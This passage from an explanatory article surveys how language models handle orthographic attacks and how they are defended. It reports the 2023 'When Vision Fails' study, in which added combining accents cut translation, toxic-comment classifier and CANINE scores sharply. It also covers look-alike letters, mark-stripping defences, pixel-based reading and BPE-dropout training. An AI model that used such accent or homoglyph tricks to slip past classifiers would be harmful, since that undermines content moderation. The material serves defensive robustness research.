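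Two other studies support the same conclusion, with reservations. According to *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), image models are harder to adapt to a new task, but once adapted they keep more of their performance as typing errors increase. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) presents a model that reads each word as a separate image. Its results show a best case, because the tests assume that an altered sentence splits into the same units as the original, which a real tokenizer would not guarantee.

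Reading text as images also loses information. After MIXAR's program trims the letters to fit, 0 and o have identical pixels, as do q and g. This matters most in codes and passwords. Optical character recognition (OCR) programs face a related problem because they have to pick a code point for each shape. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) uses ByT5 to correct look-alike errors in Uzbek, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Just over half of the look-alike errors it counts involve a single substitution.

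Processing text as images can take less computation than processing it as ordinary tokens if each unit the model reads covers a large enough area of the image. In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave images of text to existing models that accept images. This took 4.43 times fewer tokens and 70.5% less computation than ordinary text, and they report better resistance to typographic noise. In *Text or Pixels?*, Li, Lan and Zhou (2025) often saved nearly half the tokens on long texts. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) also compresses text through images, and describes itself as a preliminary proof of concept.

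### Accents that change the picture

In *When Vision Fails*, an early study of the main weakness of models that read text as images, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) added up to five combining accents to each text, chosen to degrade the model's output as much as possible. The first two rows give chrF, which scores a translation by comparing its short runs of characters with those in a reference translation.

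| System | How it reads text | No marks | Five marks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | picture converted back to text | 60.9 | 24.2 | 60.3% |
| German–English translation | picture | 57.9 | 24.5 | 57.7% |
| Toxic comment classifier | picture converted back to text | 87.6% | 31.8% | 63.7% |
| CANINE, answering questions | code points | 67.6 | 5.0 | 92.6% |

CANINE reads code points, without a tokenizer or images, and had the largest drop in score. This shows that removing the tokenizer doesn't protect a model by itself. It doesn't show that code points are the worst choice, because the tasks and scoring differ.

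People had little trouble with such text. Boucher and colleagues analyzed answers from 194 people, who retyped some marked sentences without the marks and judged whether others were toxic. Between 93.3% and 97.9% retyped the sentences correctly. Between 93.8% and 99.0% correctly judged the six sentences that the classifier had misjudged. The sentences were short, and the survey had no unmarked versions for comparison, so it could have missed a small effect on reading.

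These systems are now old, and randomly placed marks would probably do less harm. But the basic problem remains, because an accent changes the pixels whether or not it means anything.

Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting the combining marks from U+0300 to U+036F before rendering the text. They accept that banning such marks would break international text, but argue that in many settings the marks don't carry the basic meaning. However, the marks often do carry basic meaning in Vietnamese and Greek.

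The rule also affects languages unequally, because it deletes only marks that are separate code points. If a program applies NFC first, French é and Vietnamese ệ keep their marks, while Yoruba ọ̀ loses its tone mark. Hebrew and Arabic vowel marks lie outside the range it deletes, so they remain both in normal text and when attached to a Latin letter.

Boucher and colleagues suggest that, when combining marks have to be kept, models be trained on examples that contain them. They warn that a model might then learn to recognize characters that people can no longer read.

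### Training on varied splits

Developers can also keep the tokenizer and train the model to depend less on one way of splitting each word. BPE-dropout, a method from 2020, randomly skips some merges while tokenizing the training text, so "naive" might be one token one time and "n", "a" and "ive" another. After training, the tokenizer applies every merge as usual.

*StochasTok* (2025) criticizes BPE-dropout for the computation it requires and for being hard to apply to models that are already trained. Its own method tokenizes text normally, then randomly splits some tokens into smaller ones from the same vocabulary. However, *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a trained Llama model of about a billion parameters with BPE-dropout helped it handle unusual splits, including ones chosen to mislead it, better than ordinary fine-tuning did. Methods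 that sample the possible splits more evenly did about as well or better.

Training on varied tokenizations makes predictions slightly worse with the normal vocabulary. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) measures prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better. With the normal vocabulary, BPE-dropout raised the error by 1.40%. When the tokenizer could use only 2,048 vocabulary entries, which breaks text into much smaller pieces, the error was 2.37 without dropout and 1.93 with it. Training on several vocabulary sizes reduced that error to 1.46 but raised the error at the normal size by 3.44%.

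*Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) finds that using BPE-dropout in only pretraining or only fine-tuning can reduce performance. This does not necessarily contradict the Llama result, which concerns resistance to unusual splits in a different kind of model.

These methods vary only how text is split into tokens. They should help a model put "n" and "ive" back together around a Cyrillic а, but they don't teach it that the letter stands for a Latin a. A stray accent remains an extra token that the model has to learn to ignore. For a decomposed é, NFC normalization is simpler than these methods. To learn about look-alikes and stray marks, a model needs training text that contains them. Such text also made the biggest difference for the detector that Mady and colleagues trained.

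### Use in leading models

Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still relied on subword tokens. The byte and image models from 2026 described here are research projects, and the Qwen3.8 model that Zhang and colleagues converted came with an ordinary BPE vocabulary. Companies don't always publish how their newest models receive text, so one could have stopped using subword tokens since then.
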